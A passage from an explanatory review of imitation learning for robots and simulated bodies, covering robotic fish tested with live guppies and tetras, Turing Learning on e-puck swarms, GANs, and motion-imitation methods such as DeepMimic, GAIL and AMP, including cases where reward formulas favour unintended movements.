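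Their robot pulled a lure around a ring-shaped corridor with five zebrafish, where the lure and the fish could move only clockwise or anticlockwise. They tried three rules for the robot. A follower headed for wherever the fish were densest. A "despotic" robot always went clockwise. An interactive robot usually moved in the same direction as the fish near it but sometimes reversed, which gave the fish a chance to follow.

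Groups of six real fish changed direction together about 12.4 times a minute. Groups with the interactive robot did so 11.9 times, compared with 8.3 for the follower and 7.9 for the despot. Although the follower always headed for the densest part of the shoal, its groups were the most spread out, with members on average 65 degrees apart around the ring. The average was 51 degrees with the interactive robot and 35 degrees for real fish alone. Papaspyros and colleagues suspect that the follower moved too aggressively for the fish to accept it, a reaction that no comparison with recorded tracks could have revealed.

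Tests in which the robot and the fish both react to each other are still uncommon. In *Swimming with robots*, a 2026 review, Ijspeert, Mondada and colleagues found 103 papers on robots interacting with fish, but the robot adjusted to what the fish did in only 31% of them. They suggest judging a robot by whether real fish respond to it as they respond to each other, using measurements the researchers define. They also warn that a robot could pass this test even if the interaction rules differ in ways those measurements don't capture.

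### Training a robot to exploit the model

Hocke and colleagues looked for such differences by training a robot to lead a simulated guppy around a tank, then trying the same robot on live guppies. If the simulated guppy responds as a real one does, the robot should lead both about equally well. The simulated guppy is the imitator here, and the robot serves only to test how it responds.

They tested four models of a guppy:

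- **Follow** swims at a constant speed and always turns towards its nearest neighbour. It served as a simple baseline.
- **Zone** also swims at a constant speed. It turns away from a neighbour within 2 cm, aligns with one up to 6 cm away, and heads towards one up to 10 cm away.
- **Force** varies its speed, and forces push or pull it towards a preferred distance of 5 cm from its neighbour.
- **ConvNet** is a neural network trained by behavioural cloning on recordings of live guppies.

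For each model, the researchers trained a separate robot controller by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Once a second, the controller set how far the robot turned. It earned 1 point when the simulated fish entered a goal area and lost 0.1 points when the robot came within 3 cm of a wall.

The real robot pulled a 3D-printed guppy around a tank one metre square, with the same magnetic arrangement as the zebrafish robot. The robot had to lead a live female guppy back and forth between goals in two opposite corners. Each controller had 18 trials of 15 minutes.

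Hocke and colleagues compared the tank with the simulation using the *Wasserstein distance* between the two sets of goal counts. With 18 counts on each side, this means sorting both sets from lowest to highest, pairing them off and averaging the differences. If two simulated trials had 10 and 14 goals and two live trials had 3 and 9, the distance would be (7 + 5) / 2 = 6.

| Fish model | Goals per trial in simulation | Goals per trial with live guppies | Gap (95% interval) |
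|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 60.4 | 9.8 | 51.3 (44.5 to 56.6) |
| Zone | 40.7 | 5.8 | 34.9 (31.3 to 37.9) |
| Force | 50.9 | 21.0 | 29.9 (21.2 to 38.6) |
| ConvNet | 11.8 | 12.9 | 7.8 (5.3 to 11.0) |

ConvNet had by far the smallest gap. The intervals for Zone and Force overlap, so their order is uncertain. The controller trained with Force led live guppies to the most goals, 21 per trial, but simulated Force guppies followed the robot to 51, so this result doesn't make Force the most realistic model.

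ConvNet's two averages differ by only about one goal, so most of its gap of 7.8 must come from the spread of the counts. Live guppies varied much more from trial to trial than simulated ones did.

Behavioural cloning had done worst with the zebrafish but succeeded here. One likely reason is that ConvNet assigns a probability to each combination of speed and turn and then draws one at random, which avoids averaging between conflicting turns. Zone and Force were also at a disadvantage, because both were designed for groups and nobody had tuned them to guppies, so the result doesn't show that neural networks beat hand-written rules in general.

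### Is the gap really about the fish?

A controller could also do badly in the tank because its training went wrong. To check this, Hocke and colleagues ran every controller with every fish model in simulation, 50 times for each pairing. The gap was never more than 1.22 when a controller met the model it had trained with, but was between 7.90 and 47.54 when it met a different one. A controller's results therefore stayed much the same unless the fish model changed.

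They also trained five more controllers for each model from different random starting points. The variance in goals between models was about 134 times the variance between controllers trained with the same model, so chance differences in training can't explain gaps as large as those in the tank.

By this measure, the best model, ConvNet, still differed from live guppies by 7.8, about as much as the two most similar models in the same control differed from each other.

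### A poor model with one good statistic

Hocke and colleagues also compared simulated and live trials on nine measurements taken 25 times a second, including spacing, alignment, speed, turning and distance from the wall. They ranked the four models on each measurement. ConvNet had the best average rank (1.22), followed by Force (2.11), Zone (3.11) and Follow (3.56), the same order as for goals.

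The order changed on some individual measurements. Follow, the least realistic model overall, came close to live guppies in how quickly the distance between fish and robot changed. Since a Follow guppy always comes after the robot, the robot's controller had learned to hurry to the next goal and wait there, and the waiting happened to produce changes in distance much like those with live fish. Zone did badly on the same measurement because its fish switch behaviour abruptly at the edge of each zone. A researcher who looked only at this statistic could have picked Follow as a good model of a guppy, though a shoal of Follow guppies would collapse to a single point.

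All four models shared some failures. None of the simulated guppies stopped moving for long periods, as live guppies sometimes do. They also spent too much time facing the robot. Live guppies gradually became less responsive, with goals per minute falling by about 2.6% each minute, or roughly 30% between the first minute and the last. The rate rose slightly in simulation.

The models also missed the differences between individuals. Some live guppies stayed close behind the robot, while others kept a looser and more variable distance. ConvNet reproduced the spacing seen in most trials but never produced a close follower, while Zone and Force produced close followers nearly all the time. Hocke and colleagues argue that these four models represent one average fish, and that a model needs to represent a population of fish with different traits or internal states. Fitting a single network more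 accurately to all the recordings probably wouldn't be enough, unless the network could also behave like the same individual for a whole trial.

### Letting the model drive the lure

Papaspyros and colleagues instead had their fish model control a robotic lure that swam with a live rummy-nose tetra. The model was a neural network that received the last five positions and velocities of both swimmers, sampled 0.12 seconds apart, along with their distances from the wall and from each other. It output an average and a spread for the lure's next acceleration, and the software drew a random value from that distribution.

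They compared about 11 hours of the robot pairs with about 11 hours of real pairs and 16 hours of simulated pairs. They call the total difference between the robot pairs and the real pairs the *biomimicry gap*. It combines errors in the model, the robot's imperfect execution of its instructions, and the lure's imperfect resemblance to a fish.

On the scale Papaspyros and colleagues use, simulated pairs differed from real pairs by 0.13 and robot pairs by 0.20. Random halves of the real data differed from each other by 0.10. The researchers regard values up to about 0.1 as good agreement and up to about 0.2 as fair. By that standard, the simulation came close to real tetras and the robot did reasonably well.

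Alignment was a larger problem than the average shows. Headings differed by an average of 27 degrees between real partners, 38 degrees between simulated partners, and 59 degrees between the robot and its tetra. On the Hellinger scale, the error in alignment was 0.14 in simulation and 0.30 in the tank. The robot and its partner were more often too far apart to align, and when they turned back towards each other, they often faced opposite directions.

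The tetra also followed the lure more often than the lure followed the tetra. Separate curves for the fish and the lure showed this difference, but pooling their data hid it, and the angles at which they saw each other looked fairly realistic overall.

Some faults were already present in simulation. Real tetras keep a similar angle to the wall for a long time, and the correlation between their angles 30 seconds apart was still about 0.35. In simulated pairs, the correlation fell to about zero within 15 seconds. The network had trained on recordings from a different tank under different lighting, which probably contributed to the mismatch. After retraining on the new recordings, simulated pairs differed from real ones by only 0.08.

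This is less than the 0.10 between halves of the real data, but that doesn't mean the simulated tetras are more lifelike than live ones. The retrained network was compared with the same recordings it had learned from, whereas each random half contained only some of the 14 experiments and so varied by chance. The retrained network also never drove the lure, because the robot trials had finished by then.

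Part of any such gap comes from the robot's body. In *Behavioral Teleporting of Individual Ethograms onto Inanimate Robots*, two live zebrafish swam in separate tanks, each with a robot that copied the other fish's movements. The controller was as good as it could be, because it was a real zebrafish reacting to events. The fish still shoaled and schooled less than ordinary pairs, although they aligned with the robot when it was near.

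The same problem affects the guppy results. If live guppies follow a plastic replica less readily than they follow another guppy, the replica widens the gap for every model that overestimates following. The ranking of the models would probably stay the same, because they were all tested with the same replica, but the gaps shouldn't be attributed entirely to the models.

The tetra network shows that a model can come close to the behaviour of real pairs on several measurements at once. But a match in simulation isn't enough, since the model's error in alignment doubled once it had a live partner. Hocke and colleagues' test is harsher in one respect. A lure driven by the fish model mostly does what that model's fish would do, so the live partner is seldom in an unusual situation. A controller trained to get the best results it can from a simulated fish will use any exaggerated response it finds,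 and will then miss goals in the tank because live fish don't respond as strongly.

### Limits of the robot test

Leading a fish to a corner mostly tests whether the fish is attracted to a moving neighbour. A model could get this right and still be wrong about how guppies flee or decide where to go as a group. Hocke and colleagues also tested only pairs of one robot and one fish. Shoaling models are usually meant to explain larger groups, where Zone and Force might do better.

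The hardware also limited what the controllers could learn, because the robot couldn't match a guppy's brief bursts of acceleration. This made attracting a fish easier than herding it from behind. Virtual fish don't have this mechanical limit, and *Closed-loop real-virtual interactions validate 3D model of social coordination in fish* extends this kind of test to a three-dimensional model.

A more basic difficulty is that the test paired each fish model with a different controller. In a simulated trial with a stationary fish, the controller trained with Force came within 0.35 cm of the fish and spent 56% of the time nearer to it than to the goal. The controller trained with ConvNet stayed 29 cm away on average and spent under 5% of the time nearer to the fish. So the test mostly measured how well Force predicts guppies' reactions to a robot at very close range, and how well ConvNet predicts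 their reactions to one further away. ConvNet could be quite wrong about close encounters without doing much worse in the test.

The goal count also favours models whose fish are hard to lead. If a simulated guppy ignored the robot, training would have nothing to exploit, and the robot would reach few goals in simulation and probably few in the tank. The gap would then be small even though the model contained no social behaviour. ConvNet's low count in simulation, about 12 goals per trial, could partly reflect this, but its good results on spacing, alignment and distance from the wall make it unlikely to be the main explanation. Running all four controllers with live guppies and comparing each set of trials with all four models would test this directly, because every model would have to predict the same encounters.

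## A least-squares score whose best solution is the wrong robot controller

Nobody knows the rule that a guppy follows, so researchers can only compare a fish model's behaviour with a real fish's. Li, Gauci and Groß (2016), in *Turing learning*, imitated robots whose controller they already had, so they could check each copy against it number by number. They also proved that the wrong controller gets the best value on a very common score, the sum of squared differences between the target's movements and the imitator's.

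### A controller made of four numbers

The robots were e-pucks, two-wheeled discs about 7 cm across. Each has a sensor that detects whether another robot is straight ahead. The controller turns that reading into two wheel speeds, each from −1 (full speed backwards) to 1 (full speed forwards).

| Sensor reading | Left wheel | Right wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ahead | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Robot ahead | 1.0 | −1.0 |

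A robot reverses in a circle with a radius of about 14 cm when nothing is ahead of it, and spins on the spot when another robot is. This rule never drives a robot forwards, but it gathers a scattered swarm into a single cluster. Earlier work found the rule by searching a grid of possible controllers and tried it on 40 real e-puck robots.

The task was to recover the four numbers from recordings of the robots' movements, without their sensor readings. Biologists are often in this position, since they can film a fish but not what it perceives. Li and colleagues tested each candidate controller on an extra robot, the *replica*, which had the same body and sensor as the ten target robots and moved among them.

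### Why the average gets the best score

The least-squares score takes the replica's forward speed and turning rate at each moment, subtracts those of a target robot at the same moment, and squares the differences. It adds up the squares over all moments and all target robots, and a lower total is better.

The score can count a difference between the two robots' movements as an error even when both are behaving correctly. The robots are in different places and usually have different things in front of them, so the replica may be spinning because there is a robot ahead of it while the target is circling because there isn't.

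Consider one wheel, and let X be the replica's speed and Y the target's. If the two sensor readings are independent of each other, the expected squared difference splits into three parts:

E[(X − Y)²] = Var(X) + Var(Y) + (E[X] − E[Y])²

Here E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. None of the three parts can be negative, so the lowest total is easy to find:

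1. Var(Y) belongs to the target, so the imitator can't change it.
2. The last part is zero when the imitator's average speed equals the target's.
3. Var(X) is zero only when the imitator's speed never changes.

The imitator with the best score therefore ignores its sensor and always runs the wheel at the target's average speed. Li and colleagues reach the same result with calculus and extend it to sensors with more than two readings.

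In their simulations, the target robots had nothing ahead 91.2% of the time and another robot ahead 8.8% of the time. The average speed of the left wheel was therefore

0.912 × (−0.7) + 0.088 × 1.0 = −0.5504

Li and colleagues then evolved controllers using the least-squares score as the fitness function, in 30 runs of 1,000 generations each. The evolved left-wheel speed was about −0.54 for both sensor readings. The right-wheel speed was correct, but only because the target runs that wheel at −1.0 for both readings.

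They don't calculate how much worse the correct controller scores, but their figures are enough to do so. For the left wheel, the constant controller's expected error is Var(Y) = 0.912 × 0.088 × 1.7², or about 0.232. A perfect copy varies as much as the target, so its expected error is 0.232 + 0.232 = 0.464. Under these conditions, a perfect copy of any rule whose output varies has exactly twice the expected error of a constant.

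A robot with the constant controller reverses forever in a circle with a radius of about 9 cm, whatever is in front of it, so it lacks the one reaction that makes the swarm gather.

The averaging here comes from comparing two robots that are in different situations. The e-puck always does the same thing in the same situation. Averaging also failed in the example of the drivers and the boulder, but there it failed because drivers did two different things in the same situation.

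### Where the proof stops

If the chance of having a robot ahead changes during a trial, for example by rising as a swarm gathers, the best-scoring controller does react to its sensor, but too weakly. Suppose the chance is 10% in the first half of a trial and 50% in the second. The formula Li and colleagues derive for this case gives best left-wheel speeds of about −0.29 with nothing ahead and 0.04 with a robot ahead, instead of −0.7 and 1.0. Their own trials lasted only ten seconds, so the chance barely changed.

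The argument fails if the sensor readings are known. An engineer can then give the imitator the same reading that the target had and compare their speeds, as in behavioural cloning, and a perfect copy has no error apart from noise in the wheels. The readings in this experiment were arguably not very hidden, because the recordings covered every robot's position and heading, and anyone who knew how the sensor worked could have reconstructed most of the readings from them. The assumption that the readings are unknown suits animals better, because it is often unclear which parts of its surroundings an animal responds to.

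The argument also fails for a score that compares whole distributions. The target's left wheel runs at −0.7 91.2% of the time and at 1.0 the rest. On the Hellinger measure used for the zebrafish, a perfect copy has a similarity of 1 to the target, while the constant controller has a similarity of 0 because it never runs at either speed.

The theorem is a strong result about squared error between unmatched moments, but it has little bearing on other scores an engineer might use. Li and colleagues compared their method only with least squares, and a score based on speed histograms would have been much harder to beat.

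### Letting the score evolve too

Their method, *Turing Learning*, has no fixed score. It evolves a population of imitators together with a population of classifiers, in much the same way as the online fish game set human viewers against a simulation, except that here both sides keep improving. In simulation it worked like this:

1. Create 100 random imitators, each a set of four wheel speeds, and 100 random classifiers.
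2. Run each imitator on the replica among ten target robots for ten seconds, recording every robot's forward speed and turning rate ten times a second.
3. Feed each recording to every classifier, one moment at a time. At the end, the classifier labels the recording as genuine or counterfeit.
4. Reward each imitator with the share of classifiers that labelled its recording genuine.
5. Reward each classifier with the average of two percentages: the genuine recordings it labelled correctly and the counterfeit ones it labelled correctly.
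6. Keep the best 50 of each population, add 50 varied copies, and repeat for 1,000 generations.

Each generation produces 1,000 genuine recordings and only 100 counterfeit ones, so a classifier that labelled everything genuine would be right 91% of the time. The reward instead averages a classifier's accuracy on genuine recordings with its accuracy on counterfeit ones, so this classifier gets 50%, the same as guessing.

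Each classifier was a small neural network with five hidden neurons and some memory of earlier moments. This memory makes the constant controller easy to detect. A real e-puck switches between circling and spinning, while the constant controller's recorded speed barely changes and is one that real robots don't use.

### How close the copies came

Over 30 runs, the average error was 0.01 for both wheel speeds used when nothing is ahead, and 0.07 and 0.06 for the two used when a robot is ahead, on a scale from −1 to 1. The speeds for nothing ahead settled within about 50 generations, while the speeds for a robot ahead took about 200, probably because the robots spent so little time with another robot ahead.

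Small errors in a robot's controller can produce large differences in how a swarm behaves, so Li and colleagues also tested each of the 30 inferred controllers in a simulated swarm of 50 robots. All 30 swarms gathered, and after 400 seconds none was significantly more or less spread out than swarms with the original controller.

They repeated the exercise with robots that push objects into a pile and have a sensor that distinguishes objects, other robots and empty space. The average errors in the six wheel speeds were between 0.02 and 0.08. In 26 of 30 cases, the inferred controllers did not differ significantly from the original in how tightly they clustered the objects.

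Both of these rules do something useful, and such rules may be unusually easy to infer. To check, Li and colleagues generated 1,000 controllers at random and ran Turing Learning once on each. The average error was below 0.05 in over 89% of cases, but above 0.1 in 43 cases. The method therefore sometimes fails, and an engineer imitating an unknown target wouldn't have the true values needed to detect this.

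The imitators described so far had the same four-number form as the target. Li and colleagues also tried small neural networks as imitators, to see if the method works when nobody knows the controller's form. The networks learned roughly the right speeds for each sensor reading, but larger networks did worse, probably because they had more connection strengths to search.

The physical experiment used eight target robots and two replicas in a walled arena of 2 by 2.25 metres, with a camera overhead. The computer sent new candidates to the replicas by Bluetooth, and a run of 100 generations took five hours, excluding battery changes and repairs. Over ten runs, the average errors in the four wheel speeds were 0.08, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02. Li and colleagues took the median of each wheel speed, giving (−0.65, −0.99, 0.99, −0.99), and loaded this controller onto 40 real e-pucks. These robots gathered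 about as fast as 40 robots with the original controller.

Zonta, Smit and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Human Movements with Turing Learning*, applied the method to recorded human trajectories and reported human-like predictions of where a person would go next. The robot experiments could be checked against a known list of wheel speeds, but there is no equivalent for people, so this kind of application can't be verified in the same way.

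### Generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which appeared in 2014, use the same idea and became far better known. Their most prominent use was making realistic images. One neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into an image. Another, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator to make the discriminator wrong more often.

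A little probability theory explains why this avoids the averaging problem. Suppose real and generated samples are equally common, and let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities with which the target and the imitator produce a sample x. The best possible discriminator then gives x a probability of

p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

of being real. This is one half for every sample only when p and q are the same, so against an ideal discriminator the imitator has to match the target's whole distribution. If x is a ten-second recording, that includes the order of events, which a speed histogram loses. Actual discriminators are not ideal, and most of the method's weaknesses come from that gap or from what x leaves out.

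Li and colleagues say that Turing Learning and GANs were invented independently. GANs normally adjust their networks by gradient descent, which requires calculating how a small change in the generator would change the discriminator's output. Turing Learning needs only the final labels, so it can use a physical robot, for which nobody can calculate that effect.

Researchers dispute who had the idea first. *Generalizing GANs*, by Groß, Gu and colleagues, traces it to a paper that Li, Gauci and Groß published in 2013, a year before GANs. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019) traces the principle to Schmidhuber's own 1990 system, in which one network chose outputs, another predicted their effects, and the first was rewarded whenever the second was wrong. If the only effect to predict is whether an output belongs to a given set of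 real examples, the system becomes a GAN. However, the 1990 system was for exploring an environment, while the 2013 paper was already about copying an agent's behaviour.

### Classifiers that specialise

Turing Learning produces a set of trained classifiers as well as an imitator. Li and colleagues suggest using the classifiers to detect faulty robots in a swarm, but their own test is a reason to be cautious about using one as a general score for realism.

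They built 14,641 controllers by taking 11 evenly spaced values for each of the four wheel speeds, and tested how well the classifiers could distinguish these from real robots. The accuracy of each generation's highest-reward classifier rose for about five generations, then fell, and afterwards fluctuated between 62% and 80%. The accuracy of each generation's best classifier on this test rose above 95%.

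The likely reason is that imitators soon become similar to one another and close to the target. Classifiers are rewarded for distinguishing these imitators from the target, so evolution can discard a classifier that would detect a very inaccurate controller but misses the small remaining differences. Good classifiers still existed, but finding them required a separate test on thousands of other controllers.

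The test was also strict, counting a controller as detected only if the classifier labelled it counterfeit in all ten trials. A classifier that was right in 90% of single trials would detect a controller only about 35% of the time, so the low figures partly reflect this rule. With the physical robots, the drop didn't occur within 100 generations, perhaps because noise in the recordings kept the classifiers from specialising so quickly.

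Because each side's reward depends on the other, it is also hard to know when to stop. Groß and colleagues point out that an imitator that every classifier labels genuine may have faced poor classifiers. The populations can also cycle, losing solutions and rediscovering them later. Or one side may become so much better than the other that its opponents all get nearly the same reward, which gives evolution no basis for selecting among them. Groß and colleagues mention remedies from earlier research, such as keeping an archive of good past solutions.

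### What the classifier isn't shown

An imitator can't learn anything from a classifier about behaviour that doesn't affect the recordings. Li and colleagues state this limit, and their experiment comes close to it. Each classifier received one robot's speed and turning rate but no information about where the other robots were. An imitator that didn't use its sensor and switched between circling and spinning at random, with the right frequency and durations, could have been classified as genuine.

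The four-number imitators couldn't do this, because they could change speed only in response to the sensor. So the result depended partly on the researchers' choice of imitator. With a more flexible imitator, the classifier would probably need information about the neighbours as well.

Giving the classifier more information doesn't always help. Groß and colleagues warn that if recordings of the target and the imitator differ for an irrelevant reason, such as different tracking equipment, classifiers may learn to detect the equipment. The imitator then can't improve its reward by behaving more like the target.

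*Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026) describes Turing Learning as a first case of adversarial imitation with several robots, and shows how much the choice of inputs matters. A person demonstrated six tasks with a simulated swarm of three robots, and reinforcement learning trained a controller to imitate each one. The discriminator received the robot's action and 23 numbers describing the whole swarm, such as its average speed and how closely the robots were grouped.

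In one task the person quickly brought the robots together, and they stood still for the rest of the 51-second demonstration. Most of the 23 numbers therefore looked like those of a stationary swarm. The imitators also mostly stood still, edging slowly towards each other, and how well they gathered depended largely on where they started. Imitators did better when the demonstrations came from a trained controller whose robots kept moving as a group.

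In another task, the robots had to carry virtual items between two coloured patches of floor. The imitators couldn't find their way between the patches, so their visit counts and travel times were far from the demonstrator's. The discriminator could then tell imitators from demonstrator so easily that small improvements earned no extra reward. The imitators ended up moving fast at random and collecting items by accident.

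In a third task, the robots had to drive as fast as possible. The demonstrated robots drove straight until they hit something, then stopped to turn. The imitators drove in curves and never had to stop, so they had a higher average speed and earned more reward than the demonstrations, but they did not reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. Kraus and Kuckling say this failure needs further investigation.

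When the demonstrated robots drove at a steady 0.1 metres per second, the imitators stopped and started at random, even though average speed was among the discriminator's inputs. Kraus and Kuckling could not explain this failure. They suspect that their hand-picked features caused some of the problems across the tasks, and suggest removing features one at a time to find out which matter.

*Understandable Controller Extraction from Video Observations of Swarms* (Alharthi, 2022) scores controllers with eight predefined measurements of the swarm instead of a learned classifier. Alharthi objects that most earlier methods don't produce rules that a person can read and reuse, and instead evolves *behaviour trees*, which are readable branching plans made of simple conditions and movements. An engineer can inspect the resulting controller, but the method requires someone to choose the statistics,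 which a learned classifier avoids. Turing Learning's four wheel speeds were also readable, but only because Li and colleagues had fixed the form of the rule beforehand.

*Show me what you want* (2023) instead uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains robots to earn it. According to Kraus and Kuckling, the demonstrator only has to supply the robots' final positions. That makes demonstrations much easier to give, although many movements can end in the same positions.

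### Classifiers that can intervene

The judge in the original Turing test asks questions, whereas the classifiers in the swarm experiments only watched. Groß and colleagues let classifiers control the conditions under which the target behaves, and found that this produced more accurate imitators.

The first example was an artificial animal with four internal states, each with its own speed. A strong stimulus moves it from the first state to the second with a probability of 0.1 per step. If the stimulus then stays the same, the animal immediately returns to the first state. If the stimulus switches, the animal stays in the second state until it advances to the third, and from there the stimulus has to switch again. Someone who varied the stimulus at random would seldom see the later states for long.

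The best classifiers learned to switch the stimulus as soon as the animal's speed changed. Imitators trained against these classifiers recovered all five unknown values accurately, but those trained against passive classifiers, which watched while the stimulus varied at random, did not.

In the second example, a simulated e-puck had to work out where its eight distance sensors were mounted. The classifier drove the robot around obstacles and classified the sensor readings as coming from the real arrangement or a guessed one. Only the interactive version recovered the sensors' directions well, and no version accurately recovered their distance from the robot's centre.

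Groß and colleagues then tested whether reacting to sensor readings mattered. When the trained classifiers controlled the robot, their output was correct in 69.45% of 2,000 trials. When the robot instead replayed movements recorded in those trials, regardless of its current sensor readings, accuracy fell to 58.60%. Both tests used the same movements, so the difference came from choosing them in response to the readings.

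Letting classifiers intervene takes a lot of robot time, because each one needs its own trial with the target, whereas passive classifiers can all share one recording. *Turing Learning with Hybrid Discriminators* (Gu, Li and Groß, 2020) gives figures for a simulated robot calibrating a distance sensor. With 100 classifiers and ten-second trials, the active version needs 0.278 hours of robot time per generation. The passive version needs a single five-second recording, or 0.0014 hours.

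The compromise alternates the two kinds of classifier from one generation to the next, which cuts the average to 0.140 hours. Twenty generations then take about as much robot time as ten with only active classifiers. The sensor's slope (how much its reading changes per centimetre) and fixed offset were both unknown. Passive classifiers were good for finding the offset and active ones for finding the slope, and alternating them recovered both reasonably well.

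## Simulated bodies rewarded for copying recorded movement

Motion capture records the positions of a person's joints many times a second, but not the forces that moved them. Behavioural cloning needs the target's actions, so an engineer can't simply use it to make a simulated body move the same way. The simulated body has to learn suitable forces by trial and error, which requires a reward.

### A reward for keeping up with a clip

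*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to walk, cartwheel, kick and flip, learning each skill from a clip lasting between about half a second and five seconds. The main character was a humanoid 1.62 metres tall. Thirty times a second, a neural network received the positions and speeds of the character's body parts and set a target angle for each joint. Simulated motors then pulled the joints towards those angles.

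The network also received the *phase*, a number that rises from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end. At each step, the reward compared the character with the recorded body at the same phase. Unlike the least-squares score for the e-pucks, this reward therefore doesn't favour a constant average movement.

The reward is a weighted sum of four terms, each between 0 and 1:

| Term | Weight | What it compares | Formula |
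|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.65 | Angle of each joint, in radians | exp(−2 Σ error²) |
| Velocity | 0.10 | How fast each joint turns | exp(−0.1 Σ error²) |
| Hands and feet | 0.15 | Their positions, in metres | exp(−40 Σ error²) |
| Centre of mass | 0.10 | Position of the body's balance point, in metres | exp(−10 error²) |

Each term is 1 for a perfect match and falls quickly as the errors grow. If both hands and both feet are 5 cm out of place, their term is exp(−40 × 4 × 0.05²), or about 0.67. At 10 cm it is 0.20, and at 20 cm it is below 0.002. Beyond that distance, moving a foot slightly closer adds almost nothing to the reward, so a character far from the recorded movement gets little guidance towards it.

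Rewards of this shape are still used. *Teleopit* (2026), a system for controlling a humanoid robot with a headset, tracks 14 body parts with the same kind of curve. The paper notes that the width of each curve sets the range of errors over which that reward term is informative.

Like other averaged scores, the sum can hide a weak component. A character could in principle score zero for its hands and feet and still receive a total reward of 0.85.

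### A backflip without the flip

Two parts of the training procedure mattered greatly. *Reference-state initialisation* starts each attempt at a random point in the clip. A character learning a backflip sometimes begins upside down in mid-air and receives the high reward for that position long before it can jump well enough to get there. *Early termination* ends an attempt when a body part such as the head or trunk touches the ground, and the character gets no reward for the remaining time.

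Peng and colleagues retrained four skills with one of these parts switched off. They measured each character's total reward as a fraction of the maximum, starting each attempt from a fixed pose and not ending any early. Most of the figures come from a single training run.

| Skill | Full method | No reference-state initialisation | No early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
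| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

When trained without reference-state initialisation, the backflip kept 92% of its reward, but the character only made a small backwards hop and stayed upright. The researchers discovered this by watching the movement. They don't break the reward down by term, but a backflip begins and ends on the feet, and a hopping character can probably match many of the joint angles in between by bending and straightening its limbs at the right moments. Measuring how far the trunk rotates in the air would have distinguished the hop from a flip.

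The spin kick scored slightly higher without reference-state initialisation, though a difference of 0.01 means little with so few runs.

Without early termination, the three acrobatic skills scored less than half as much. Early termination prevents, among other things, a character from falling over and miming the movement on the ground, where it can still bend its joints at the right times. Peng and colleagues don't say which skills led to this behaviour.

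A simulated character can also copy a movement well without achieving the movement's purpose. A character trained only to imitate a baseball pitch hit a randomly placed target in 5% of trials. One trained with an added reward for hitting the target succeeded in 75%. One trained with the target reward alone succeeded in 93%, but it ran towards the target with the ball instead of throwing it.

### Letting a discriminator set the reward

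Peng and colleagues chose the terms and weights of their reward by hand. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), the method that Ho and Ermon built on the occupancy measure, uses a discriminator instead, as Turing Learning does. The imitator's controller π and the discriminator D push the same quantity in opposite directions:

minimise over π, maximise over D: E_target[log D(s, a)] + E_imitator[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

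D(s, a) is the estimated probability that action a in situation s came from the target. (Ho and Ermon instead define D as the probability that it came from the imitator.) H(π) measures how random the imitator's actions are, and λ sets how much that randomness counts.

Training alternates between the discriminator and the imitator, as in a GAN, but the imitator learns by reinforcement learning. It receives the reward −log(1 − D), which grows as D approaches 1. With an ideal discriminator and λ set to zero, the objective is lowest when the imitator's occupancy measure equals the target's.

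Ho and Ermon trained the target controllers on a known reward, so they could judge the imitators by that reward instead of by D. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the target's performance with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of it. But cloning needed less data on a simple reaching task, and GAIL required about as much practice in simulation as training the targets from scratch.

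### Copying a style

*AMP* (2021), short for "adversarial motion priors", combines a discriminator for the style of a movement with an ordinary reward for its purpose, such as reaching a place or striking an object. Motion capture contains no actions, so the discriminator judges pairs of consecutive frames. It learns to output 1 for recorded pairs and −1 for the character's. The style reward is

r = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

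where D is now a score and not a probability. The reward is 1 at D = 1, 0.75 at D = 0 and 0 at D = −1.

The character can draw on a whole library of movements because nothing ties it to a particular clip or phase. The researchers gave one character 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running by eight people and had it travel at different speeds. It walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5, although nobody had programmed the changes of gait. When the library contained only walking, it never reached the higher speeds.

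Characters trained with the older tracking reward usually copied single clips more accurately than those trained with AMP. After the timing of each copy was aligned with its clip, AMP had a larger average error in joint positions for 18 of 20 movements. On the front flip, its error was 0.43 metres, compared with 0.28 for tracking, and the character tended to shuffle forwards instead of flipping. A tracking method can prevent this by ending an attempt when the body strays too far from the clip. AMP can't do the same because it has no phase to indicate which pose the body should be in.

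The discriminator's inputs also mattered. When the researchers left out the speeds of the body and joints, a character that should have rolled held a fixed pose on the ground. Supplying the speeds directly helped, even though two consecutive poses in principle already contain information about speed.

A character trained on a large library may also copy a few movements and ignore the rest, a problem known as *mode collapse*. Each pair of frames can then look real even though the character's repertoire is much too small.

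### When loitering pays

A discriminator scores one step at a time, while reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of a whole attempt. If attempts differ in length, the total can favour the wrong behaviour even when the score for each step is sensible.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show that this depends on the formula for the reward. GAIL's −log(1 − D) is never negative, so an extra step can't reduce the total. Another common choice, log D, is never positive, so an extra step can't increase it. Suppose the target finishes a task in 10 steps, and later steps count as much as earlier ones:

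| Behaviour | Steps | D at each step | Total of −log(1 − D) | Total of log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the target and finishes | 10 | 0.5 | 6.9 | −6.9 |
| Loiters | 100 | 0.2 | 22.3 | −160.9 |
| Gives up at once | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.6 |

The loiterer looks less like the target at every step, but −log(1 − D) gives it more than three times as much total reward. With log D, stopping after one very unconvincing step scores higher than both alternatives.

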